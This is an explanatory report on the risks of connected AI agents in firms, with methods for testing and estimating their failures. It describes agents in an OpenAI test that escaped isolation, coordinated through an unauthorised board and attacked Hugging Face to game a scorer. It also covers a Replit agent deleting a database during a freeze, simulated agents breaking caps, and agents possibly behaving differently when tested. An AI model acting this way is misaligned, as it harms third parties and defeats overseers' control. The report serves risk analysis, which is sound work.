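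Authorities combat human cartels with monitoring, penalties and leniency for informers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research that adapts these methods to agents, but it is still unclear whom to hold responsible and how to distinguish harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

A firm cannot reverse a deal by itself. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then notices the mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of the several-day negotiation, so it closes the deal above the new limit. Inside one firm, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the hardware, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

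The table shows which controls a firm can apply alone and which need other parties. It draws mainly on the controls that Reid and colleagues recommend.

| Problem | The firm alone | A contract | A shared platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | Spell out the terms in each order | Agreed definitions of key words | A common message format, with both sides confirming the terms |
| Unequal information | Human approval of large deals | Standards of conduct and a dispute procedure | Records of past conduct linked to a lasting identity |
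| Price coordination | Review of the pricing agent's reasoning | A duty on every seller to monitor its agents and share the data | Market-wide monitoring and automatic suspension |
| Irreversible deals | A fresh check of the agent's limit before it commits | A right to cancel within a set period | A delay before deals become final |
| Overuse of a shared resource | A limit on its own agents | Limits for every participant | Enforced quotas or prices |

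A firm that limits its own use of a shared resource may leave more for its rivals, so limits need to apply to everyone, and the platform has to enforce them.

### Settling the conflict inside one firm

When both agents work for one firm, the simplest change is to score them on a shared measure. If each agent in the game receives the average of the two scores, both get 3 when both are moderate, 2.5 when one inflates its demands and 2 when both do. Each agent now scores half a point more by being moderate, whatever the other does, and the firm does not need to detect inflated demands.

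For the retailer, the shared measure could be profit after the cost of holding stock. If borrowing costs 8 per cent a year, holding an extra $60,000 of stock for three months costs $1,200 in interest. The inventory agent can compare this interest, plus storage and spoilage costs, with the profit from sales the retailer would otherwise lose, but only if it has access to the cost figures.

Firms often tie part of their managers' bonuses to company profit for the same reason. A manager may resist a new bonus formula, but the firm can change an agent's instructions in minutes. Under a shared measure, though, one manager or agent may leave the effort to another, and both may gain by manipulating the measure, as the coffee roasters did with net income.

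Limits on total spending stop order-splitting more directly. The retailer could require approval once orders for a product exceed $10,000 in any 30-day period, across all agents and suppliers. The second order of $9,999 would then need approval. A rolling period is safer than a calendar month, which would let an agent order on the 31st and again on the 1st without approval.

Ordinary software should track the total paid to each customer, because Ma and colleagues' agents checked past payments less often under pressure. The software also has to reserve money before an agent spends it. Suppose a customer has received $30 of the $40 allowed, and two agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees $10 left and pays it, which brings the customer's total to $50.

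The best evidence that such limits can be repaired comes from Ma and colleagues' follow-up. They used one set of agents to diagnose the failure and change the workflow's controls, then ran the new version 20 times with one model. The total stayed within the cap every time, but an auditing agent reported other possible problems in nine runs. A firm that repeats this test should also count how many deserved payments the new control blocks.

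A limit on total spending does not determine which department should get the money. If the money is allocated first-come, first-served, each agent has a reason to claim its share early. Someone with authority over both departments therefore has to set priorities, such as how much the retailer will pay to avoid running out of a product.

Human managers usually take such disputes to a common boss or a regular planning meeting. This works partly because disputes between people escalate slowly, while two agents could go through all the retailer's steps before the next meeting. The retailer could make both agents stop work on an order once they have overridden each other twice, and send the order to the named owner. If the owner receives many such cases each day, the retailer needs to change the agents' targets.

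There is little evidence on how well this arrangement works with agents. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) notes that few tests combine a hierarchy, unequal information and decisions over a long period. An owner's authority can distort agents' judgement of facts. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents investigating an incident wrongly blamed an outside vendor in 1.7 per cent of runs when an intern made the false claim, and in 20 per cent when the claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewing agent. The owner should therefore decide between priorities and leave the agents to establish facts from the records.

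Setting limits on agents' goals can also prevent escalation. If the inventory agent is told to "maximise availability", it has a reason to order more even when the product almost never sells out. A goal such as "keep availability between 97 and 99 per cent, with at most six weeks of stock" gives it a point at which to stop, though it may then miss a profitable opportunity outside those limits.

A fixed target is not always safer. The coffee roasters behaved well when told to maximise net income and misbehaved when given a target that no model had reached in ordinary runs. The target should be achievable, and the instructions should specify which rules still apply if the agent is going to miss it. In the coffee experiment, adding one sentence that prohibited fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued revenue legitimately, including by selling coffee below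 cost, so a revenue target also needs a minimum margin.

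## Which failures have been observed in practice?

The overspent compensation and the inflated coffee trades happened in simulations, and the retailer's split orders are hypothetical. In real use, the better-documented incidents at organisations that have adopted agents involve a single agent. The best-documented failure of a large group of agents happened during a test at OpenAI, an AI developer, in July 2026. The lack of other cases would offer little reassurance if few organisations have connected their agents.

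### Few firms had connected their agents by mid-2026

By mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had seen no firm deliberately connect agents across several business functions. They found in the same consultations that organisations commonly had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some customer-service systems also pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist. This is usually a single handoff that includes the whole original query, and often only one agent is active at a time, so the agents have little chance to misunderstand each other.

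Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for the consultations, which covered online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, so a practice found in one firm in ten could easily have been missed. Products for connecting departments are also already on sale. The same report mentions an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across departments, and a trial by the Australian telecoms company Telstra in which agents detect network outages and move critical applications to working hardware.

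Some small firms have gone further than the organisations in the consultations. Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) describes a small business that ran a multi-agent system in production, under human direction, from February to July 2026 and recorded about 4,000 working conversations. Takase reports one team's experience and makes no claim about agent systems in general.

Exposure will also grow if agents take over on-call work, which means responding to faults in computer systems at any hour. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal to make agents the first responders and call a person only when an agent gets stuck. Even the proposal's author, who has founded a company based on the idea, expects most teams to refuse.

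### Incidents that needed only one agent

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which provides tools for building software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes. It issued several damaging commands without asking for approval for each. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion in a public post (cited in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, 2026). A single agent was enough to cause the loss, and requiring a person's approval for each destructive command could have prevented it.

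Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed this, saying that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. On Amazon's account, the error passed from an agent to a person, much as it would pass from one agent to another in a cascade.

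SaaStr, which runs conferences for software companies, reported four incidents in one week among its 20 or so agents. In one, a sales agent tested two versions of an offer without approval and promised free conference tickets in the second. SaaStr says that none of the incidents was catastrophic and that it resolved most of them with the vendor. The ticket error could have been worse if the sales agent had been connected to a booking agent that accepted the offer as valid and issued the tickets before anyone noticed.

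News reports can also blame agents for failures they did not cause. After outages in November 2026 at organisations including Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary said that an unnamed contact suspected a superintelligence. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* lists more ordinary explanations: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that AI did contribute indirectly to some outages, because IT teams were hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found and some of the fixes caused system failures.

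### Accounts of agents failing together

First-hand accounts of failures between an adopter's agents are harder to find and to verify. Kulkarni's *What Broke When We Let Agents Talk to Each Other* describes agents that kept delegating and re-planning failed steps without finishing, while costs rose. The system now sends a step to a person after two failed re-plans and pauses when spending reaches twice the estimate. The account is unverified and comes from a personal blog, but the failure is plausible and does not clearly match any of Gradient Institute's six failure modes. An organisation that records its own incidents should therefore allow for failures outside those six.

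Some accounts that read like incident reports are invented. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes three agents responding to a slow database at 2:17 a.m. One doubles the database's capacity, another removes the apparent excess to save money, and a third sends it more traffic. The database goes down two minutes later. This hypothetical is a good example of conflicting objectives, but it should not count as evidence that such failures occur. Before counting a case, a risk manager can check that it names an organisation and a date and rests on a first-hand account.

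### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

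Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the group and sent over a thousand messages. One agent took on a coordinating role and sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine of the agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, states that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Most were trying to pass tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents expected the test's automated scorer to check how they had found an answer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.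 OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Messages from other agents changed what some agents did. One recognised that the attack was unauthorised and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and some of them tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's figures are approximate. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and these agents were often unreliable. The data was also missing a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says that any removal important to its conclusions was marked.

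### What the incident means for other organisations

OpenAI owned the infrastructure and could stop any of the agents, yet the agents formed a multi-agent system that nobody had planned. The HR, IT and finance agents in the earlier example did the same on a much smaller scale. Single-organisation governance gives a firm the authority to intervene, but to use it, someone with that authority has to know what the agents are doing.

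At OpenAI, some warning signs did not reach the people who needed to know about them. An internal team saw message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warnings of this kind. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI linked its agents to it.

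The incident is a poor guide to how often office agents would behave like this. The agents were assigned to break into software, whereas an office agent might process invoices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with impossible tasks, and the model most responsible was unusually persistent and for internal use only. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers normally get. In later tests, it found that adding ChatGPT's production harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

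That result comes from one test that the developer ran on its own product. A hundredfold reduction would leave the expected number of incidents unchanged if organisations ran a hundred times as many comparable tasks. Some of the same conditions occur in offices, where agents write to shared locations and may have targets they cannot meet. A firm can reduce the problem of impossible targets by letting agents report that a task is impossible without counting the report as a failure. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification in such cases.

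AI developers and evaluators reported several other incidents that summer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases involving models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, all of which occurred during tests. These cases show that agents can exceed their limits, but they reveal little about how agents fail together. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents inside AI companies.

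### The best evidence for each failure mode

The table grades each failure mode by the evidence closest to ordinary business use. From lowest to highest, the grades are a hypothetical example, a laboratory test, a public experiment, an incident at an AI developer, and an incident at an adopting organisation. A higher grade does not mean stronger proof of the cause, because researchers can change one condition at a time in a laboratory but not in a real incident.

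| Failure mode | Evidence closest to practice | Grade | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | OpenAI's agents shared a false belief about scoring and acted on it | Incident at an AI developer | Some agents may have formed the belief independently |
| Communication failure | In the AI Village, an agent told to look up a list created an empty file instead | Public experiment | A single case |
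| Monoculture collapse | Kim and colleagues found that models often choose the same wrong answer | Laboratory test | Shows shared errors, not the collapse of a working system |
| Conformity bias | An OpenAI agent dropped its objection after another agent's message | Incident at an AI developer | Other agents refused to join |
| Deficient theory of mind | Cemri and colleagues found agents that withheld information or failed to ask for it | Laboratory test | Other faults could explain the same behaviour |
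| Mixed motives | Ma and colleagues' agents together broke a compensation cap, and coffee roasters made inflated trades | Laboratory test | Simulated firms under deliberate pressure |

No failure mode reaches the highest grade, although a fuller search might find a case that does. Communication failure may be closest, because Reid and colleagues report that GitHub's engineers have also seen unreliable handoffs and blame "missing structure, not model capability", but this is a general observation rather than a documented incident.

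The Hugging Face incident might also contain examples of deficient theory of mind or mixed motives. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another group was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause. The other group may have misjudged what its peers needed or may have put its own work first, but we can't tell which from the message alone.

A lower grade does not mean that a failure is less likely. Monoculture, for example, is hard to observe because agents that share a blind spot do not flag the problem. A firm should use the grades to decide where its own tests would add most, and monoculture and theory of mind are good candidates.

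### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety

If few organisations connect their agents, few failures between agents will occur, even if connected agents fail often. Organisations also have little reason to publish a failure that harmed only themselves. If a retailer lost a bulk discount because its agents split an order, probably nobody outside the firm would hear about it. The Hugging Face attack became public because it damaged another company. OpenAI's agents had been misusing its internal systems since May, but the company described this publicly only in August. Some failures also go unnoticed, as one of Anthropic's incidents did for months.

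Public databases can include only disclosed events. Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They excluded another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source. The number of records depends heavily on who publishes. A single security-research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted. Controls that work seldom get reported, and for 390 of the 487 records the sources do not establish how the controls performed. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using their counts to estimate failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

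The way researchers classify incidents can also hide failures in interactions between agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases and sorts them by what went wrong between agents and people, so a failure between two agents has no category of its own.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) does include a category for groups of agents. It assigns 52 of 62 incidents mainly to a single agent and only seven to a group. However, it assigns each incident to the first layer of control that could have stopped it, starting with the individual agent. Under this rule, the manufacturer's misread chart would count as a single-agent failure, because a check on the forecasting agent would have caught it. The purchases, overtime and lorry bookings by the other three agents would not change the classification.

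When Telukunta and colleagues counted every layer involved, interaction between agents played a part in 17 of the 62 incidents (27 per cent). This figure is also uncertain, because a language model did the initial coding and a model from another company agreed with it only moderately well (an agreement score of 0.64). The incidents include deliberate attacks, such as malicious instructions that one agent relayed to another, so the 27 per cent does not measure only accidental failures.

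A firm can avoid this bias in its own records by noting which agent made the first mistake, which agents acted on it and where someone could have stopped it. The firm should also record errors that staff caught in time to prevent damage, because most of these would never reach a public database.

### Are tight restrictions working?

The lack of reports may also mean that organisations are managing their agents well. Narrow limits on customer-facing agents may be one reason, and OpenAI's later tests suggest that ordinary production safeguards can make a large difference.

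Kumar and colleagues' registry cannot show whether requiring a person's approval prevents harm. Real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the records about agents that needed approval, compared with 54 per cent for fully autonomous agents. But the first group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are security disclosures or research demonstrations, which rarely involve real harm. The fully autonomous group contains many more real attacks and accidents. Among failures without an attacker, harm was about as common for semi-autonomous agents (16 of 17 records) as for fully autonomous ones (13 of 16).

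A firm can look for better evidence in its own logs. If its restrictions are working, the logs should contain errors that a check stopped before another agent acted on them. If the logs contain no errors, the agents may be reliable, they may have had too little contact to fail together, or the logs may not capture what passes between them. The firm could plant a known error at a handoff to see whether the logs record it. Even if a restriction has stopped many errors, that is evidence only about how the firm runs its agents now, not about what would happen if it removed the restriction or connected the agents to another department.

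## How can the risk of an unseen failure be estimated?

An organisation that has never seen its agents fail together still has to judge how likely such a failure is and how much harm it would do. Staff can use the system's design to work out what might go wrong, deliberately cause some of those failures where they do no harm, and calculate how common the rest could be. These methods don't require a record of past failures, but some of their results are much weaker than they look.

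### Listing failures before they happen

Estimating the risk starts with listing what each agent reads and can change, including shared folders and databases, and who relies on its output. Reid and colleagues advise looking for jobs that only one agent can do. At the manufacturer, the demand forecast is such a job.

Staff then apply failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety-critical industries such as aerospace, to one step of the work at a time. They list the ways the step could fail, the effect of each failure and anything that would reveal it. The table shows this analysis for the handoff from the forecasting agent to the procurement agent.

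| How the handoff could fail | Effect | What would reveal it today | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quantity is ten times too high | About $3.8 million of unneeded materials | Nothing, until managers notice unusual activity | Range check against past sales |
| The quantity is in thousands, not single units | An order a thousand times too small | A shortage in the factory | A field for the unit |
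| An old forecast arrives again | Materials for last quarter's demand | Nothing, if the forecast has no date | A date field and an age limit |
| The same forecast arrives twice | A double order | A stock count weeks later | A unique number for each forecast |
| One product is missing | No materials for that product | A gap in the factory schedule | A check against the full product list |

Traditional FMEA also scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Without a failure record, the likelihood score is a guess, so the manufacturer should first deal with failures that are both expensive and hard to notice, such as the tenfold error.

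Published uses of FMEA on LLM agents are still limited. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to sort alerts from a system performing simulated audits. Fixed rules sent 10,210 marginal alerts to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. These counts measure how much the rules reduced human review, not whether they sorted the alerts correctly.

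System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts decide which losses to avoid, map who or what controls each action, identify when an action would be unsafe, and work out what could lead to it. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), they can check whether each action might be absent, incorrect, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. An STPA of the procurement agent's orders could reveal the stacked 10 per cent safety margins, because the order is too large even though no agent has made a mistake.

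Analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a hypothetical calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and emails colleagues the reason.

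Doshi and colleagues identified the people involved and what they value, such as privacy, then looked for behaviour that could cause them to lose it. They arrived at two rules. An email must contain nothing that is private from its recipient, and every change must trigger one email to each attendee. Software outside the agent would enforce both. In a formal model of the system, an automatic checker found leaks without such rules and none with them. However, the check did not cover a working agent, and the rules depend on private information being labelled correctly.

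STPA can take a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. The manufacturer could limit the analysis to actions that are hard to reverse, such as orders and transport contracts. A language model can help staff work through the checklist, but it may overlook the same failures as the agents.

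### Does the test measure the right thing?

These methods list possible failures but don't estimate how likely they are, so the firm also has to run tests. A test is useful only if it is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure and supports the conclusion drawn from it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. For each kind, the table gives an example of a test at the manufacturer that lacks it.

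| Kind of validity | What it requires | A test that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the relevant cases | 500 forecasts from database figures and none from charts |
| Criterion | Scores match a trusted standard or real outcomes | A planning benchmark on which high-scoring teams of agents cause as many late orders as low-scoring ones |
| Construct | The measurement reflects the quality of interest | A coordination score that counts messages of agreement, and so rewards agents for all accepting 105,000 |
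| External | Results carry over to other settings | A two-day trial with tidy messages, for agents that will run for months and read scanned letters |
| Consequential | Acting on the result does no serious harm if the result is wrong | A pass on average forecast error that leads the firm to remove the procurement agent's spending limit |

A test can be valid for one decision but not another. Average forecast error is a reasonable way to choose between two forecasting agents, but it is a poor guide to the rare, huge errors that a spending limit guards against.

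### From simulation to real work

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, so that the firm finds as many failures as possible while their effects are still small and reversible.

In a simulation, the real agents work in an invented environment, such as a market with made-up customers and suppliers. The firm can run months of trading quickly, repeat them from the same starting point and change one condition at a time, so simulation is good for finding problems that develop over many exchanges, such as two agents adapting to each other. But simulated documents tend to be tidier than real ones, and a more detailed simulation is harder to match to a particular company.

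The second stage is a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment. The agents might read the manufacturer's real sales reports and fill in its real order forms, but no order reaches a supplier. A sandbox can reveal practical faults, such as a misread chart or a missing permission, but not how suppliers would react.

A pilot uses the agents for real work on a small scale, perhaps for one product, with extra supervision. It shows how staff and suppliers respond, but the supervision can hide failures. Suppose the forecasting agent makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 forecasts, and planners who review every forecast correct 18 of them, so only two do any damage. If the firm counts only those two, it will expect two damaging errors per 1,000 forecasts after the launch, but without the reviewers there will be 20.

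The firm should therefore count every correction as a failure. Some corrections are easy to miss, such as an employee answering a question that one agent should have asked another. Before the full launch, the firm can remove the extra supervision from part of the pilot, limiting that part to orders it can cancel.

The last stage is full deployment with monitoring. Only this stage has enough real work to reveal very rare failures, including some that nobody listed. Automatic monitoring mostly looks for known problems, so staff and customers need an easy way to report anything odd.

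If the error rate jumps from one stage to the next, the firm should find out why before it approves the next stage.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If the manufacturer's agents complete 300 independent runs in the sandbox without a serious failure, the firm can use about 1 per cent as a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent and smaller when *p* is higher. For *n* clean runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show it.

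Real work may also be harder than the test. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the firm has seen no failures, it should apply the factor to the upper bound, because any multiple of an observed rate of zero is still zero. A factor of 3 would raise an upper bound of 1 per cent to 3 per cent, or up to 60 expected failures in 2,000 monthly runs.

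| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | With a safety factor of 3 | Expected failures in 2,000 monthly runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% | 180 |
| 300 | 1% | 3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.6 |

One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and two would raise it to about 2.1 per cent.

The choice of factor is a judgement, but the firm can check it against a pilot. If ordinary errors are five times as common in the pilot as in the sandbox, a factor of 3 was too low for those errors and probably for rarer ones too.

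For the rarest and most expensive failures, testing requires an impractical number of runs. In the earlier example, the forecasting agent was worth having without a daily check only if the chance of a $15 million error was below about 1.3 per cent a year. With one forecast a week, that is one error in 3,900 forecasts. Confirming with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below this limit would take 11,700 forecasts without such an error, or 225 years of weekly work. Simulated forecasts are faster, but a safety factor of 3 would triple the number needed. A range check that limits the loss is a much cheaper way to make the agent acceptable.

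### When clean runs count for less

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same case usually aren't. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three models extracted official hazard statements for nine chemicals, with ten runs per chemical. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in its 90 runs. Treating these runs as independent gave an estimated failure rate of between 0.05 and 3.6 per cent, depending on the starting assumptions. Counting each chemical only once raised the top of the range to 33.5 per cent.

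A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed on three chemicals every time and never failed on the other six, so nine of every ten runs added no information. Similarly, 300 runs on 30 different forecasts may provide only as much information as 30 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent on the failure rate. The manufacturer would learn more from 300 different forecasts.

The test cases also need to match the mix of real work. Suppose the forecasting agent makes a serious error on 0.1 per cent of reports with tables and 5 per cent of reports with charts. If one test report in ten has a chart and the rest have tables, the measured error rate will be about 0.6 per cent. If half of all real reports have charts, the actual rate will be about 2.6 per cent. To account for this, Tunctürk and colleagues estimate a failure rate for each type of input, then weight the rates by how often each type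 occurs.

A change to the system weakens the evidence further. Reid and colleagues warn that a new tool or reworded instruction effectively creates a different agent, so the 300 clean runs no longer apply directly. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment whenever the model, the instructions or the mix of tasks changes, and releasing the new version only if it passes. The firm should add new cases each time, because a new version may fail where the old one did not. It should also ask its vendor for a fixed, dated version of the model, since a vendor can update a model without changing its name.

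Differences between test and deployment conditions can change the failure rate by far more than a safety factor of 3 allows for. The production safeguards that OpenAI tested after the Hugging Face incident could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. A firm that tested agents with such safeguards and then deployed them without them could underestimate its failure rate by a similar factor.

### Planting an error on purpose

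In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces a rare error instead of waiting for one to occur. At the manufacturer, the tester changes 10,500 to 105,000 in a sandbox forecast and lets the four agents continue. Reid and colleagues propose measuring the total cost in materials, overtime and transport, and the time a supply-chain manager takes to trace the problem to the forecast. The tester should also record which agents act on the number and which check, if any, stops the error.

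Planting an error shows how much damage it would do but not how often it would occur. The firm can estimate the frequency separately. Reading a chart involves only one agent, so the firm could test that agent on 3,000 different charts without running the whole system. If the agent makes no tenfold error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1 per cent per chart. The firm then plants the error in 50 runs of the whole system. Suppose 40 of them each end with $3.8 million of unneeded materials on order. With one chart a week, the expected loss is up to about $158,000 a year (52 × 0.1% × 80% × $3.8 million), before any safety factor. This covers only one kind of error, and the 80 per cent is an estimate from 50 runs.

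*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to lost, incomplete and corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task. About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When part of a message was missing, the share of silent failures rose to 76.2 per cent. The 80.2 per cent figure applies only after a fault has occurred, so a firm can't use it as its own failure rate.

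How the agents were arranged mattered more than which model they used. Switching to a "flat" workflow, which often gave agents another route to the missing information, rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failed runs. Switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent. The manufacturer could test this by letting the procurement agent read the sales database as well as the forecast.

Planting every error at every handoff would take too long. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without a planted error and measured how each agent's output changed. They used these measurements to predict how sensitive the whole system would be under different conditions. The predicted and measured sensitivity rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical prediction. The tests used question-answering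 tasks and three Qwen models, so a firm would have to repeat the measurements on its own agents. Yu, Lu and colleagues also caution that their scores measure the response to planted errors, not the probability of failure.

An injection test can mislead if the fault never reaches its target, so Zhou and colleagues checked that each fault had arrived before counting the result. The test can also mislead if the system is already too faulty. In Boston and colleagues' simulated audits, runs with planted errors looked the same as clean runs because defects in how the parts fitted together hid the difference. A firm should fix such defects before running the test.

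An agent may also never see the evidence that would expose the planted error. *SSCBench* (2026) examines this problem in agents that must make the right tool call to see the contrary evidence. If the procurement agent never opens the sales database, the test shows that it failed to look but not whether it would have ignored the data.

Red teaming is a broader search for weaknesses in which testers try to make the system fail. They might give two agents contradictory goals, withhold a fact from one of them, set an impossible deadline or add an agent that malfunctions. Software can automate some simpler disruptions. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a program that can drop a message, make a tool time out or delay a model's response, and that marks the affected step in the log.

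Red teaming can find failures that were missing from the original list, but it does not measure how often they would occur in normal work, because the testers choose the hardest conditions they can think of. If they break the system in 12 of 40 attempts, the firm has up to 12 faults to fix, but it cannot conclude that 30% of ordinary tasks would fail.

### Compared with what?

A failure rate of 1 per cent may be good or bad, depending on the alternative. One alternative is a single agent, so the firm should compare its system with the best single agent available. In Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of the three models failed in one of 90 runs, while GPT-5-mini alone failed in none. The vote protected against the Qwen model, which failed in 30 runs, but a firm choosing only one model would not have chosen Qwen.

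The one failed vote happened after a connection error removed one of the three models. One of the remaining two had missed a hazard statement, so the statement did not get the two votes it needed. The firm should therefore also test the rule that combines the agents' answers, including what happens when an agent is unavailable.

The other main comparison is with the people who do the work now. This comparison is fair only if the people and the agent get the same cases and information, and if the firm counts severe errors separately from small ones. People's records have statistical limits too. If planners have made weekly forecasts for ten years without a tenfold error, the upper bound on the rate of such errors, based on 520 forecasts, is still about 0.6 per cent per forecast. The firm can also plant the 105K error in the planners' reports and see how many planners notice it.

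After launch, the firm should keep comparing the agents' current results with their early ones, because a slow decline is hard to see from one week to the next.

### Using a model to count failures

A firm can have a judge model look for failures in the logs of its test runs. Reid and colleagues recommend calibrating the judge against people's verdicts on a representative sample. The firm should repeat the calibration whenever it changes the judge, the agents' models, their tasks or the connections between them.

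Calibration also lets the firm correct the judge's count. Suppose the judge catches 80 per cent of real failures and wrongly flags 3 per cent of good handoffs. If it flags 6 per cent of all handoffs, the estimated failure rate is (6% − 3%)/(80% − 3%), or about 3.9 per cent. In general, the estimate is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate.

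This correction works badly for rare failures. If only 10 of 10,000 handoffs are real failures, the same judge catches eight of them and raises about 300 false alarms. A small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can then change the corrected count by more than the number of real failures. The judge is still useful, because people can review about 308 flagged handoffs instead of 10,000.

A random sample may contain too few real failures to measure the judge's catch rate, so the firm should add planted failures to the sample. Even if the judge catches all of 20 planted failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 14 per cent. The judge may also miss the same types of failure as the agents it judges, so the planted failures should include those types.

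An agent's stated reasoning may be a plausible story rather than the real cause of its action. If the judge reads that reasoning, the firm should have the judge compare it with what the agent did.

### Do tests predict behaviour at work?

There is little direct evidence that tests predict how agents will behave in use. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a "wide validity gap" between tests of multi-agent systems and what happens after launch, because existing methods rely on simplified simulations. Many benchmarks for single agents also leave out qualities that matter at work. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six other benchmarks and finds that only one measures whether an agent gives consistent results, and none measures robustness to changed conditions.

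The more encouraging results, such as Yu and colleagues' correlation of 0.84, mostly come from predicting one test's results from another's. Tunctürk and colleagues used three models' separate results to predict that their majority vote would fail in 3.6 to 6.2 per cent of cases. Their estimate from the votes themselves was 1.2 to 5.0 per cent, so the prediction was roughly right but somewhat pessimistic. However, both estimates came from the same runs, and neither involved real users. Even predictions from one test to another can fail. Ma and colleagues found that models' rankings on different workplace risks were only weakly related.

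Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In the Hugging Face incident, the test's scorer gave OpenAI's agents a reason to attack, which ordinary office work might not have done. Agents that are more careful when they recognise a test would be a bigger problem for a deploying organisation, because they could pass the simulation and the sandbox, then fail in real use. The incident does not show whether agents behave this way.

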